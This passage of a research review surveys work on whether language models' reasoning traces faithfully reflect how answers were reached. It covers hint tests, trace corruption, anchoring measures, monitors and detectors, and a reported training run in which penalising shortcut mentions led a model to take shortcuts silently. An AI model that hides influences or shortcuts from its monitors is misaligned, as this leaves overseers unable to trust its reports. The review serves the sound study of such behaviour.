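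Qiu and Agarwal also found that, on problems the model had failed in 12 tries, the copy solved at most 3% without the solution and between 41% and 64% with it. With the solution, it also recovered more often after an error. But when they asked it whether a partial attempt was correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 26% of the attempts that contained an error. Its token scores were little better, because its average disagreement with the model was not consistently higher on wrong attempts than on correct ones. The scores could still be useful at particular tokens, since an average can hide a few well-placed corrections. Still, the case for SDPO depends on the copy seeing where an attempt went wrong, and these results suggest that it often just solves the problem again from the solution.

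In a blind check of its new successes on those hard problems, a third closely reproduced the supplied solution and only 46% were self-contained derivations. On a second set of problems, 88% were self-contained. This supports the concern that GOLF and *STaR* risk rationalisation by supplying answers for the problems on which a model is most likely to rely on them.

When the model and the copy are both in thinking mode, any gain must come from the solution, because without it their predictions would be identical. In this setting, ordinary OPSD left the three models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting accuracy, while a variant called Purified OPSD left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. Robert and Qader explain that the variant shows a copy the answer without the problem to estimate which of the copy's preferences come from the answer alone, then removes those preferences. The gains are small,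 but they are the clearest sign that a model can learn from a hidden solution once training filters out the shortcuts.

### Guidance that reveals less

If a full solution encourages shortcuts, a less revealing hint might work better. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful comparison. For each of 5,319 problems, the researchers prepared six versions of the help, all ending with the same answer but containing different amounts of reasoning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on short attempts with thinking off, while the copy that saw the help had thinking on. They then tested the trained model with thinking on. Its accuracy before training was 80.2%.

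| What the copy sees besides the question | Average length in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central idea and the answer | 76 | 2.15 |
| The key steps and the answer | 284 | 2.80 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 |
| The complete trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

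The model achieved more than half of the largest gain without help. The polished solution added another 1.3 points, but this difference is not statistically reliable after correcting for testing six versions. The complete trace was nearly 400 times as long as the bare answer but did no better. With a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end every version tested was below the starting accuracy.

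Other audits replaced the solution with irrelevant material. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) gives the copy a worked example from another problem, with an instruction not to treat it as a hint. Qiu and Agarwal cite it as evidence that the gains can persist after such a replacement. But Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that scores were about two points lower with solutions or key steps from another problem than with those from the same problem.

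Li, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a copy of the model that saw only a final answer. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the answers were correct, and to 40.8% or 42.2% when they were wrong, depending on how the researchers had altered them. With OLMo-3-7B-Think, both correct and wrong answers lowered accuracy. The copy's scores evidently depend on whether its prompt includes extra text, as well as on the content of that text.

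Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, make the best case for revealing less of the solution. They have a larger model turn each solution into an outline that lists the starting facts, the goal, the constraints and an ordered series of operations. For the worked problem, the operations might be to count the multiples of 4 and of 6, find the numbers on both lists, and subtract them so that each number counts once. Averaged over three contests, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 43.1% with outlines and 41.1% with full solutions, the middle one 64.3% and 61.7%, and the largest 65.4% and 63.6%. Zhao and colleagues chose the best stage of training for each contest using that contest's scores, which inflates the results for every method. With the smallest model, the spread between training runs was also as large as the gain.

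Robert and Qader propose a general rule that extra information helps if the model could reconstruct it at test time, and harms if the model would have to memorise or presuppose it. By this rule, a plan or a comment on an error should help, and a final answer should harm. They rank bare answers as the riskiest kind of help, though they acknowledge that the evidence for this ranking is incomplete. The audits only partly support the ranking. Li, Xue and colleagues found that bare answers lowered scores by an average of 5.0 points across five models, and full solutions by 1.0, as the rule predicts. But in the experiment by Zhang, Chow and colleagues, bare answers did as well as complete traces.

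### Full solutions and bare answers

Two results on imitation seem to conflict. On MATH-500, Kim and colleagues found that training on traces written with a full solution in view led to scores about 25 points lower than training on traces written without one. Lee and colleagues found a drop of only about one point when the prompt showed the correct answer with a neutral instruction.

The difference is better explained by what the prompt showed the model. The instruction can't explain it, because Kim and colleagues' prompt was neutral too. It gave the correct solution and then told the model to solve the original question correctly, without asking it to aim for a particular answer. A model given only the answer still has to find the steps, so with a neutral instruction it can reason much as it would have anyway. A full solution with its thinking supplies every step, and the model can just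 condense it. Kim and colleagues' comparison supports this, since removing the thinking brought responses back almost to their normal length. A supplied answer can therefore spoil training data in two ways, by giving the model a target to write towards or by giving it finished reasoning to summarise.

Lee and colleagues used only problems that their model could solve unaided, which may also have made the bare answer look better than it is. They tested the neutral instructions only on MATH-500, and performance might suffer more on harder tests, as it did when they asked the model to aim for the answer.

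These explanations apply to imitation, where the model learns from whatever the informed writer left out. When a copy only re-scores the model's own attempts, the length and style of those attempts can matter more than how much the copy sees. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues kept the help the same but replaced the short attempts with long ones in thinking mode, the gains turned into losses, whether the copy saw bare answers, polished solutions or complete traces. The training signal also covered only the first 1,024 tokens of the longer attempts, so length and style may not fully explain the losses. But the result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that SDPO did the most harm to models that reason at length.

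This favours revising from finished write-ups, as Generative Self-Refinement does, over revising from whole traces. Kim and colleagues' imitation test covered only two cases, a full solution and no solution, so the harm from training on revisions that a model wrote from write-ups remains unmeasured.

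## Testing whether a revised trace reflects how the answer was reached

A careful reader can tell whether a trace is coherent and supports its answer, but can't tell the forward revision of the worked problem from the backward one. To find out whether the model relied on what it wrote, a researcher has to change something, such as the prompt, the trace or the question, and observe the effect on the answer. Checking validity first still makes sense because it takes less work, and because an invalid step makes a trace a poor explanation and poor training material, however the model produced it.

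### Correct answers with invalid traces

Programs can rarely check an argument in ordinary language. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, got around this with artificial word problems, such as one about the number of organs in the manatees of a salt marsh. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities every step needs, so it can check a trace step by step. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested one on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths:

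| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces were well formed and free of arithmetic errors. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in some step, which a reader would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem. Such a mistake can leave the answer unchanged. For example, a step might use the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands when both are 21.

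The 31.6% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary mathematics. Arithmetic in these problems wraps around at 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. Wrong steps therefore lead to the right answer by luck unusually often. The trend is more informative than the figure itself, because the traces became less reliable as soon as the problems were longer than those in training, even though the training data contained no bad traces.

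A model can also stay accurate after training on traces that make no sense. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first tenth of the sentences in every training trace, the resulting model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 60.1% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on intact traces. If accuracy holds steady after training on revised traces, that is therefore weak evidence that the revisions make sense.

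In a more realistic case, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's traces on medical exam questions. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but the share of individual steps that a judge model flagged for factual errors also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. The absolute level varied between judge models, but the share increased with every one they tried. Two clinical experts, who reviewed 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, each found an increase of about 13 points. Discarding wrong answers doesn't solve the problem, because the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training.

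Some of this increase came from answer-visible traces. When the stronger model couldn't produce enough correct traces for a question, Jiang and colleagues showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that option. These traces made up only 4.3% of the training set, but leaving them out reduced the average increase in faulty steps from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a sample of 500 questions. The answer-visible traces also covered the questions the stronger model found hardest, so they may have contained more errors for that reason.

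Agreement within a group of traces is a weak sign that a trace is valid. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, sampled 32 attempts per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept the correct ones. For each of 126 problems, they picked the traces most and least similar to the other correct attempts in meaning and wording. Annotators who didn't know which was which found unresolved errors or missing support in 22% of the most similar traces and 35% of the least similar. Agreement would be an even weaker sign among revisions written from the same prompt, which may resemble each other because they share a source.

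All of these results are about validity, and Puduppully and colleagues say explicitly that they did not measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer. But in one of their experiments, changing the question revealed something that reading the original traces could not: some of the models' apparent planning was a tendency to calculate towards the usual endpoint. The traces contained almost no unnecessary steps, as they would if the models planned which steps they needed, but every training problem had asked for the last quantity in the chain of calculations. When the researchers kept the text of the 20-operation problems but asked about a different quantity, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all of the extra steps led towards the quantity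 that the original question had asked for.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness compares a model's answers to the same question with and without a hint in the prompt. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in both cases, the models' traces often omitted the input that had changed their answers.

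*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version, run on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The model had to take a position on a matter of judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The hint was evidence of the user's views, placed in either the user's message or a tool result. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

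Gema and colleagues required more than a mention. A model can name the user's politics once, endorse the same politics throughout its answer and never write that it is tailoring the answer. They therefore counted a trace as open only if it recorded the decision to tailor. Their main measure is the share of all hinted responses that follow the preference without recording that decision:

silent following = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

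If half of the answers follow the hint and 60% of those have traces that mention it, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers follow the hint with no mention of it in the trace.

All 15 models were less open about hints from a tool than about identical hints in the user's message, and less open about implied preferences than about stated ones. They followed hints without disclosing it 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the hints came from a tool, and the gap was 6 to 17 points among the five largest models. These comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates, because a second judge model counted more traces as open for every model tested.

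In a revision, the critique and the other attempts play the role of the hint. An agent that receives them through a tool, for example as test results or stored lessons, may acknowledge their influence less often than a model that finds them in the user's message. Asking for acknowledgement does not reliably fix this. When the prompt told the models to attribute every piece of information to its source, the gap between tools and messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. Four of the seven more often followed hints in the user's message without acknowledging them.

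Gema and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch the tailoring. The monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it read the context, the trace and the answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including the trace improved its score by at most 0.02 for hints in the user's message and by no detectable amount for hints from tools, so most of what this monitor could detect was already visible in the answer.

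Comparable figures for the leading closed models don't exist. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" from earlier models, along with lower faithfulness in some scenarios. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its automated audits, but less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not routinely include faithfulness in its safety reports. The developers also use different tests, so these findings can't be used to rank their models.

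### Cutting and corrupting steps

Other tests alter the trace and leave the prompt unchanged. The standard versions date from 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues. A researcher can cut the trace short and ask for an answer at once, remove a step, insert a mistake or reword the text. If the model's answer depends on the written steps, damaging those steps should change the answer.

In the forward revision, for example, we could change "There are 8 of those" to "There are 6 of those", delete everything after it and let the model continue. A model that relies on the written count will get 25 + 16 − 6 = 35. A model that still answers 33 did not use the written count. It may have settled on 33 before it wrote the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and counted again. The original step was a rationalisation only in the first case.

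Rewording the steps tests whether a model has hidden information in its exact choice of words, which Davies and Bearman explain is possible in principle. If accuracy drops when someone rewrites the steps without changing their meaning, the original wording affected the answer in a way that a reader can't see.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) both damaged reasoning traces and measured the models' internal activity. For nine open models, they converted the internal activity at each step into a probability for the correct answer, and treated a value above 0.3 as a sign that the model had committed to that answer. They compared this with whether the trace had stated the answer yet, and the two matched at only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the internal signal had already stopped changing while the model kept writing what looked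 like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance.

The 61.9% figure doesn't measure faithfulness, because a well-organised trace states its answer at the end, and any model that can predict the answer earlier will show a mismatch before then. The replacement experiment is better evidence because it shows directly that the final answer didn't depend on the replaced text. Even so, some of that text may have been a genuine check that found no errors, and removing such a check wouldn't change a correct answer. The result is consistent with the pre-committed answers that Cox and colleagues found. It comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

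### Predicting answers to altered questions

If a trace describes how a model decides, it should help someone to predict the model's answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this idea into a score. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts the first model's answer to a related question. It does this once without the trace and once with it. The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is:

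gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the trace raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33% of the possible improvement. The explanations improved prediction for every model in the paper, so traces can contain information about a model's behaviour even when they leave things out.

For the worked problem, the related question could be the earlier one about numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 6 or by 10. A reader of either revision would expect the model to subtract the 3 multiples of 30 and answer 16 + 10 − 3 = 23, but a model that had worked backward might multiply 6 by 10, subtract the single multiple of 60 and answer 25. However, a good predictor would expect 23 without reading the trace, because 23 is correct. The score therefore works best on questions where a model's answer is hard to guess,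 such as whether a patient's records indicate heart disease.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used this score to study the effects of training models to write shorter traces. They tested 15 combinations of three open models, three training methods and different length limits. They measured faithfulness by the gain in prediction. To measure monitorability, they planted a hint and tested whether a monitor that read only the trace could tell that the hint had influenced the answer.

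The gain in prediction fell in 11 of the 15 combinations. In Olmo3-7B, one method shortened the traces by about 70%, and the gain fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But a different method shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter traces alone don't explain the drop. Monitorability was mostly preserved. When the hint was a user's opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting point (on a scale where 1 is perfect), even with traces up to 70% shorter.

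The diabetes questions show how one of the two properties can change without the other. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor. After one kind of training, it still stressed glucose but predicted diabetes in about half of its responses for patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. The gain in prediction fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, mostly because the model had become so erratic that no explanation could have made its answers predictable. It is debatable whether this is a loss of faithfulness, because the trace is a worse guide to what the model will do but may describe each decision as well as before. A monitor that only has to notice an outside influence is unaffected as long as the model keeps mentioning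 that influence.

Monitorability did fail under the strictest length limit. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a hint favouring a wrong option to each medical question. One such hint was "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Qwen3-4B's monitorability score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Qwen3-8B tended to stop mentioning the hint. Qwen3-4B often kept it but presented it as support for its own medical argument, in lines such as "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A test that only checks whether the trace mentions the hint would pass these responses, although they look just like rationalised traces.

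Revision can also shorten traces, as it did in the ThinkTwice example. In the experiments on training for brevity, the loss of monitorability on the medical questions depended on how much shorter the traces had become, not on their final length. This is a reason to run the hint test on revisions as well as first attempts, although there is no evidence here that revision reduces monitorability as much as training for brevity does.

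### Three measures of anchoring

The tests described so far require many new responses from the model. Peng and colleagues propose three measures for existing traces that were written to reach a known answer. They call the answer's influence on a trace "anchoring". As before, Q is the question, A the answer and R the trace.

Lexical anchoring is the overlap in wording between trace and answer. It leaves out common words and words that already appear in the question, and gives rare words more weight:

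lexical anchoring = sum of weight(w) × min(count of w in R, count of w in A) ÷ sum of weight(w) × (count of w in A)

Both sums run over the remaining words w of the answer. The score is 0 if none of these words appear in the trace and 1 if they all appear at least as often as in the answer.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the visible answer reduces the model's uncertainty about what to write next. Uncertainty here means entropy, H, which is 0 when the next token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely:

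trajectory anchoring = average over all positions of [H(next token | Q, earlier tokens) − H(next token | Q, A, earlier tokens)]

Suppose that, at one point in the trace, the model would write "12" or "24" with equal probability given only the question, but "12" with probability 0.9 given the answer as well. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so this position contributes 0.53 bits.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how predictable the trace makes the answer. It uses the average log-probability, to base 2, of the answer's tokens:

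probabilistic anchoring = [log-probability of A given Q and R − log-probability of A given Q] ÷ [− log-probability of A given Q]

Peng and colleagues limit the score to between 0 and 1. If the answer's average log-probability is −2.0 from the question alone and rises to −0.5 with the trace, the score is (−0.5 + 2.0) ÷ 2.0 = 0.75, meaning that the trace moved the log-probability three-quarters of the way to 0, the value for a certain answer.

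A sound derivation also scores high on this measure, because it is meant to lead to the answer. After "25 + 16 − 8", the number 33 is almost certain, whether the model worked forward to the answer or backward from it. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning has some predictive power and treat only a disproportionately high score as suspicious. Their data were mostly open-ended requests with long written replies, where good reasoning needn't reveal the exact wording of the reply. For a problem with a short numerical answer, a high score is very weak evidence of rationalisation unless answer-blind traces for the same problem score much lower.

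Trajectory anchoring comes closest to testing an influence on the writing, because it compares the model's predictions with and without the answer. It was also the measure that exposed a failed remedy. These are the average scores, on scales that Peng and colleagues set by comparison with answer-blind traces and with copies of the answer itself:

| Instruction, with the answer visible | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
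|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to get from question to answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats against revealing it | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording but increased the answer's influence on each next token. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Anyone who checked only for leaked words or early statements of the answer would have thought the instruction had worked.

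### How well detectors do

All of these methods produce rates or averages, but someone who reads a single trace wants to know about that trace. FaithCoT-Bench, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, compares detectors with expert labels on individual traces. The score is F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the unfaithful traces and raises few false alarms. These are averages over the benchmark's four sets of questions, calculated from its published scores:

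| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Insert a mistake | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Cut the trace short | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Judge model, step by step | 67 | 62 | 51 | 39 |
| Judge model, whole trace | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

A judge model that reads the whole trace did best, though far from perfectly. Inserting mistakes worked better on mathematics, where it reached 67 for Llama, than on knowledge questions, because an altered step matters only if the answer depends on it. Judging step by step usually did worse than judging the whole trace, since a step can be wrong and still show how the model reasoned.

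Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write misleading traces that are harder to detect. The drop in F1 from left to right partly supports this, but F1 for random guessing also drops, because the stronger models wrote fewer unfaithful traces and a high F1 is harder to reach when there are fewer to find. All four models are now well behind the frontier.

A bigger problem is that the experts labelled traces by visible signs in the text, which a judge model can also look for. Damaging the trace might correctly show that a polished argument had no effect on the answer, but the benchmark would count this result as a mistake. The judge's lead therefore shows only that it agrees with careful readers.

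### A before-and-after test for revisions

The hint test is easy to adapt to revision because the other attempts already contain answers that might act as hints. The procedure below, which is a proposal and not an established test, measures how far a model's revisions depend on an answer in the prompt and whether the model acknowledges using it.

For the worked problem, the model would revise attempt 1 or 2 many times with each of four prompts. The prompts are identical except for attempt 3:

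| Version | Attempt 3 in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Absent | Left out |
| Original | 25 multiples of 4, 16 of 6 and 8 of 12. 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. |
| Answer swapped | 25 multiples of 4, 16 of 6 and 8 of 12. 25 + 16 − 8 = 35. |
| Step and answer swapped | 25 multiples of 4, 16 of 6 and 6 of 12. 25 + 16 − 6 = 35. |

The wrong answer should be one the model seldom reaches by itself. That rules out 37, which the model reached in attempt 2 through a natural mistake. Running the prompt without attempt 3 shows how often the model answers 35 anyway.

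The test then checks whether each revision ends in 35 and, if so, whether the trace acknowledges taking the number from an earlier attempt. Suppose 2 of 100 revisions end in 35 when attempt 3 is absent, and 40 of 100 do when its answer is swapped. The swap then accounts for about 38 of the 40. If 10 of the 40 openly adopt the earlier answer, the rate of silent following is 0.40 × (1 − 0.25) = 30%. A revision shouldn't count as open if it only mentions attempt 3 in passing or claims that attempt 3 confirms a result the model had worked out independently.

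The two swapped versions distinguish two kinds of dependence. When both the step and the answer are swapped, a model can reach 35 by copying a coherent but false argument, which is ordinary contextual drag. When only the answer is swapped, the steps in the prompt still lead to 33. If the model then writes that there are 6 multiples of 12, it has changed a true step to fit the swapped answer, which is a clear case of rationalisation.

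A model that keeps answering 33 may still rely on supplied answers in other cases. On a problem this easy, it can calculate the answer and reject 35, but it might still use a supplied answer that is correct and gives it no reason for doubt. The test should therefore include problems that the model usually fails without help, where it can't easily check the number. Researchers can also compare the original version with the absent one, since higher accuracy with the original shows that the model used something in attempt 3. To test whether agreement between attempts influences the model, they could put 35 at the end of several attempts instead of one.

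Published experiments already include parts of this procedure. Lewis-Lim et al. gave the model a sentence presenting a wrong answer as the consensus among colleagues, then checked whether the model followed it and whether the trace revealed that it had. Cheng et al. tested wrong drafts and measured accuracy and similarity, but not whether the trace acknowledged the draft.

The wording of the revision prompt can spoil the second measurement. GOLF's mathematics prompt tells the model not to mention the earlier attempts or the feedback, so a trace that doesn't mention them would show only that the model followed the instruction. A researcher would have to remove that instruction for the test, or report only how often the revisions follow the swapped answer. The results also apply to a model and a prompt, not to any single trace. Rerunning the revision with a different answer shown to the model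 produces a new trace, and the model may have produced the original one differently.

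## Revising so that the reasons improve and not only the wording

Telling a model to hide a visible answer is a poor way to stop it from writing towards that answer. As the anchoring scores showed, the instruction slightly reduced the overlap in wording between trace and answer but increased the answer's influence on each token. Peng and colleagues compare the effect to telling people not to think of a white bear. Methods that work better either give the model something else to do or base the feedback on what actually influenced its answer.

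### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues' alternative has two stages, and the answer stays in the prompt during both:

1. The model writes an outline. Each line has a label from a fixed list of eight, such as plan, retrieval, inference, evaluation or backtrack, and a short description of the step without its result. The model may write "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5".
2. The model writes the full trace, following the outline.

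For the worked problem, the outline might be: plan to count each group and correct for the overlap; infer what a number in both groups must be divisible by; count those numbers; check that each number is counted once. A model that follows this outline has to explain where the 12 comes from, which was missing from the backward revision. But because the model has the answer, 33, when it writes the outline, it can still choose steps to fit that answer.

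The outline lowered all three anchoring scores compared with a plain request to explain how to get from question to answer. Lexical anchoring fell from 41.9 to 30.3, trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 33.3 and probabilistic anchoring from 52.3 to 40.8. The share of traces that scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38.0% to 54.8%, but nearly half still showed a strong influence on at least one of the two.

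Models also omitted labels or let details of the answer slip into the outline. Peng and colleagues therefore trained the writer to follow the format. They then trained Qwen3-8B on traces of each kind, written for 100,000 chat requests whose reference replies came from another model:

| Training traces | Open-ended requests | Long conversations | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 58.1 | 70.0 |
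| Plain explanation | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Told to hide it, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Outlines were the best kind of training trace on every measure, but all the trained models scored below the untrained one on GPQA-Diamond and AIME. On AIME, even the best version recovered only about 30% of the accuracy lost by training on plain explanations. The chat requests contained little contest mathematics, so training on them might have lowered the AIME score with any kind of trace. No AIME result is given for a model trained on answer-blind traces, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from seeing the answer.

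Such a comparison exists for open-ended requests, on a smaller set of 16,000. A model trained on plain explanations scored 44.0, and one trained on the best of three attempts made without seeing the answer scored 46.7. Outlines raised the score to 48.2 with prompting alone and to 55.1 with the trained writer. When a different model wrote and judged the data, the four scores were, in the same order, 35.4, 39.2, 39.6 and 44.0. Outlines written by prompting alone were therefore barely better than the best of three attempts.

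The derive-first instruction that Lee and colleagues tested removed almost three-quarters of the training penalty, even though it also required the model to reveal the answer only at the end. This doesn't mean that the answer influenced the traces less, since hiding the answer also brought small gains on open-ended requests in the table above. The derive-first instruction also required the model to work out the answer, which it could do because Lee and colleagues used only problems that it could solve unaided. A model explaining another model's long reply may have no derivation of its own that leads to that reply.

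### When feedback penalises the wording

Training can teach concealment even if nobody asks for it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage with the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

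During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention then rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the terms would have mistaken this for a large improvement.

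In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although the evidence comes from a single pair of runs.

The same thing could happen when a critic judges a revision by how it reads. Suppose the model writes "the answer is 33, so the overlap must be 8" and the critic objects that this reasons backward. The model can either work out why the overlap is 8 or delete the sentence, and a critic that checks only for such sentences will accept both revisions. If the critic's verdict also determines the reward, training will favour deletion because it is easier.

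### Telling the model which words mattered

Feedback can improve an explanation if it contains evidence about what influenced the answer. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested this with a method called SR-NLE:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It writes an explanation of that answer.
3. It receives feedback on the explanation. This is either its own written critique or a list of the five words in the question that mattered most to the answer.
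4. It revises the explanation but keeps the answer. Steps 3 and 4 run up to three times.

The list of words can come from asking the model or from its internal calculations. One version uses attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. Another uses gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each word's representation would change the answer.

Wang and Atanasova tested the explanations by inserting a random adjective or adverb into each question. When the insertion changed the model's answer, they counted its explanation as unfaithful if it didn't contain the new word. In an invented example, a model answers that "a man is walking his dog" implies that the man is outside, but changes its answer when the sentence becomes "a man is virtually walking his dog". The explanation of the new answer should mention "virtually".

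These are average results for four models with seven or eight billion parameters, on three sets of 1,000 questions about common sense and simple logic:

| Explanation | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| First explanation | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 explanations | 49.7% |
| Revised with the model's own critique | 47.6% |
| Revised with words the model named | 37.2% |
| Revised with words chosen by gradients | 36.3% |
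| Revised with words chosen by attention | 36.0% |

Revision reduced the share of unfaithful explanations by up to 18.8 percentage points, mostly in the first round. The revised explanations were longer, which makes them more likely to contain any given word. But length can't account for the whole reduction, because written critiques produced the longest explanations and the smallest reduction.

If the inserted word is on the list of important words, the model can pass this test just by copying it into the explanation. For example, "He is virtually walking his dog, and people walk dogs outside" would pass, although it ignores what "virtually" means. The result therefore shows that revision can make explanations mention influences they had left out, but it doesn't show that they describe those influences correctly.

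These explanations are also written openly after the answer, so they are justifications from the start, and Wang and Atanasova acknowledge that the method may not work for reasoning traces. A similar critique of a revised trace could still be useful. If swapping the answer in attempt 3 changes the revision's answer, the critique could include this result and prompt the model to explain it. The resulting text might record more accurately where the answer came from, but a copied answer would still not be derived from the reasoning.

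### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Revising individual explanations doesn't change how the model writes new ones, so several groups have tried to train models to write more faithful traces. One such method is Hase and Potts's (2026) counterfactual simulation training. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes it as rewarding traces that help a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model will do when its input changes.

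This turns the prediction test for faithfulness into a training signal. For example, suppose a model copies the answer 33 from attempt 3 but writes the steps as if it had derived the answer itself. A simulator that reads this trace will predict that the model would still answer 33 if attempt 3 said 35. If the model answers 35 when attempt 3 is changed, the prediction is wrong, and the trace gets a lower reward than one in which the model states that it used attempt 3. But the reward can detect only the influences that are varied during training. If the training changed the numbers in the question but never the other attempts, the reward would not detect the copying.

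### Making the answer depend on the trace

Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want information to pass from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, with no direct route from prompt to answer. They tried four changes to GRPO's update:

- The first stops the answer's tokens from using the prompt's tokens directly while the update calculates its loss.
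- The second leaves that calculation intact but blocks learning through those direct connections.
- The third, called CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the trace contribute to changes in the model's weights.
- The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, so that relying on it directly becomes less rewarding.

In one test, a one-billion-parameter model learned arithmetic from questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. All four changes made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

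A trace can mention the guess and still be a rationalisation, because an argument written to reach the guessed number will contain that number. Jia and colleagues therefore also altered the guess, either in the prompt or where it appeared in the trace, and measured how much each alteration shifted the model's answer probabilities:

balance = (shift from altering the trace − shift from altering the prompt) ÷ (sum of the two shifts)

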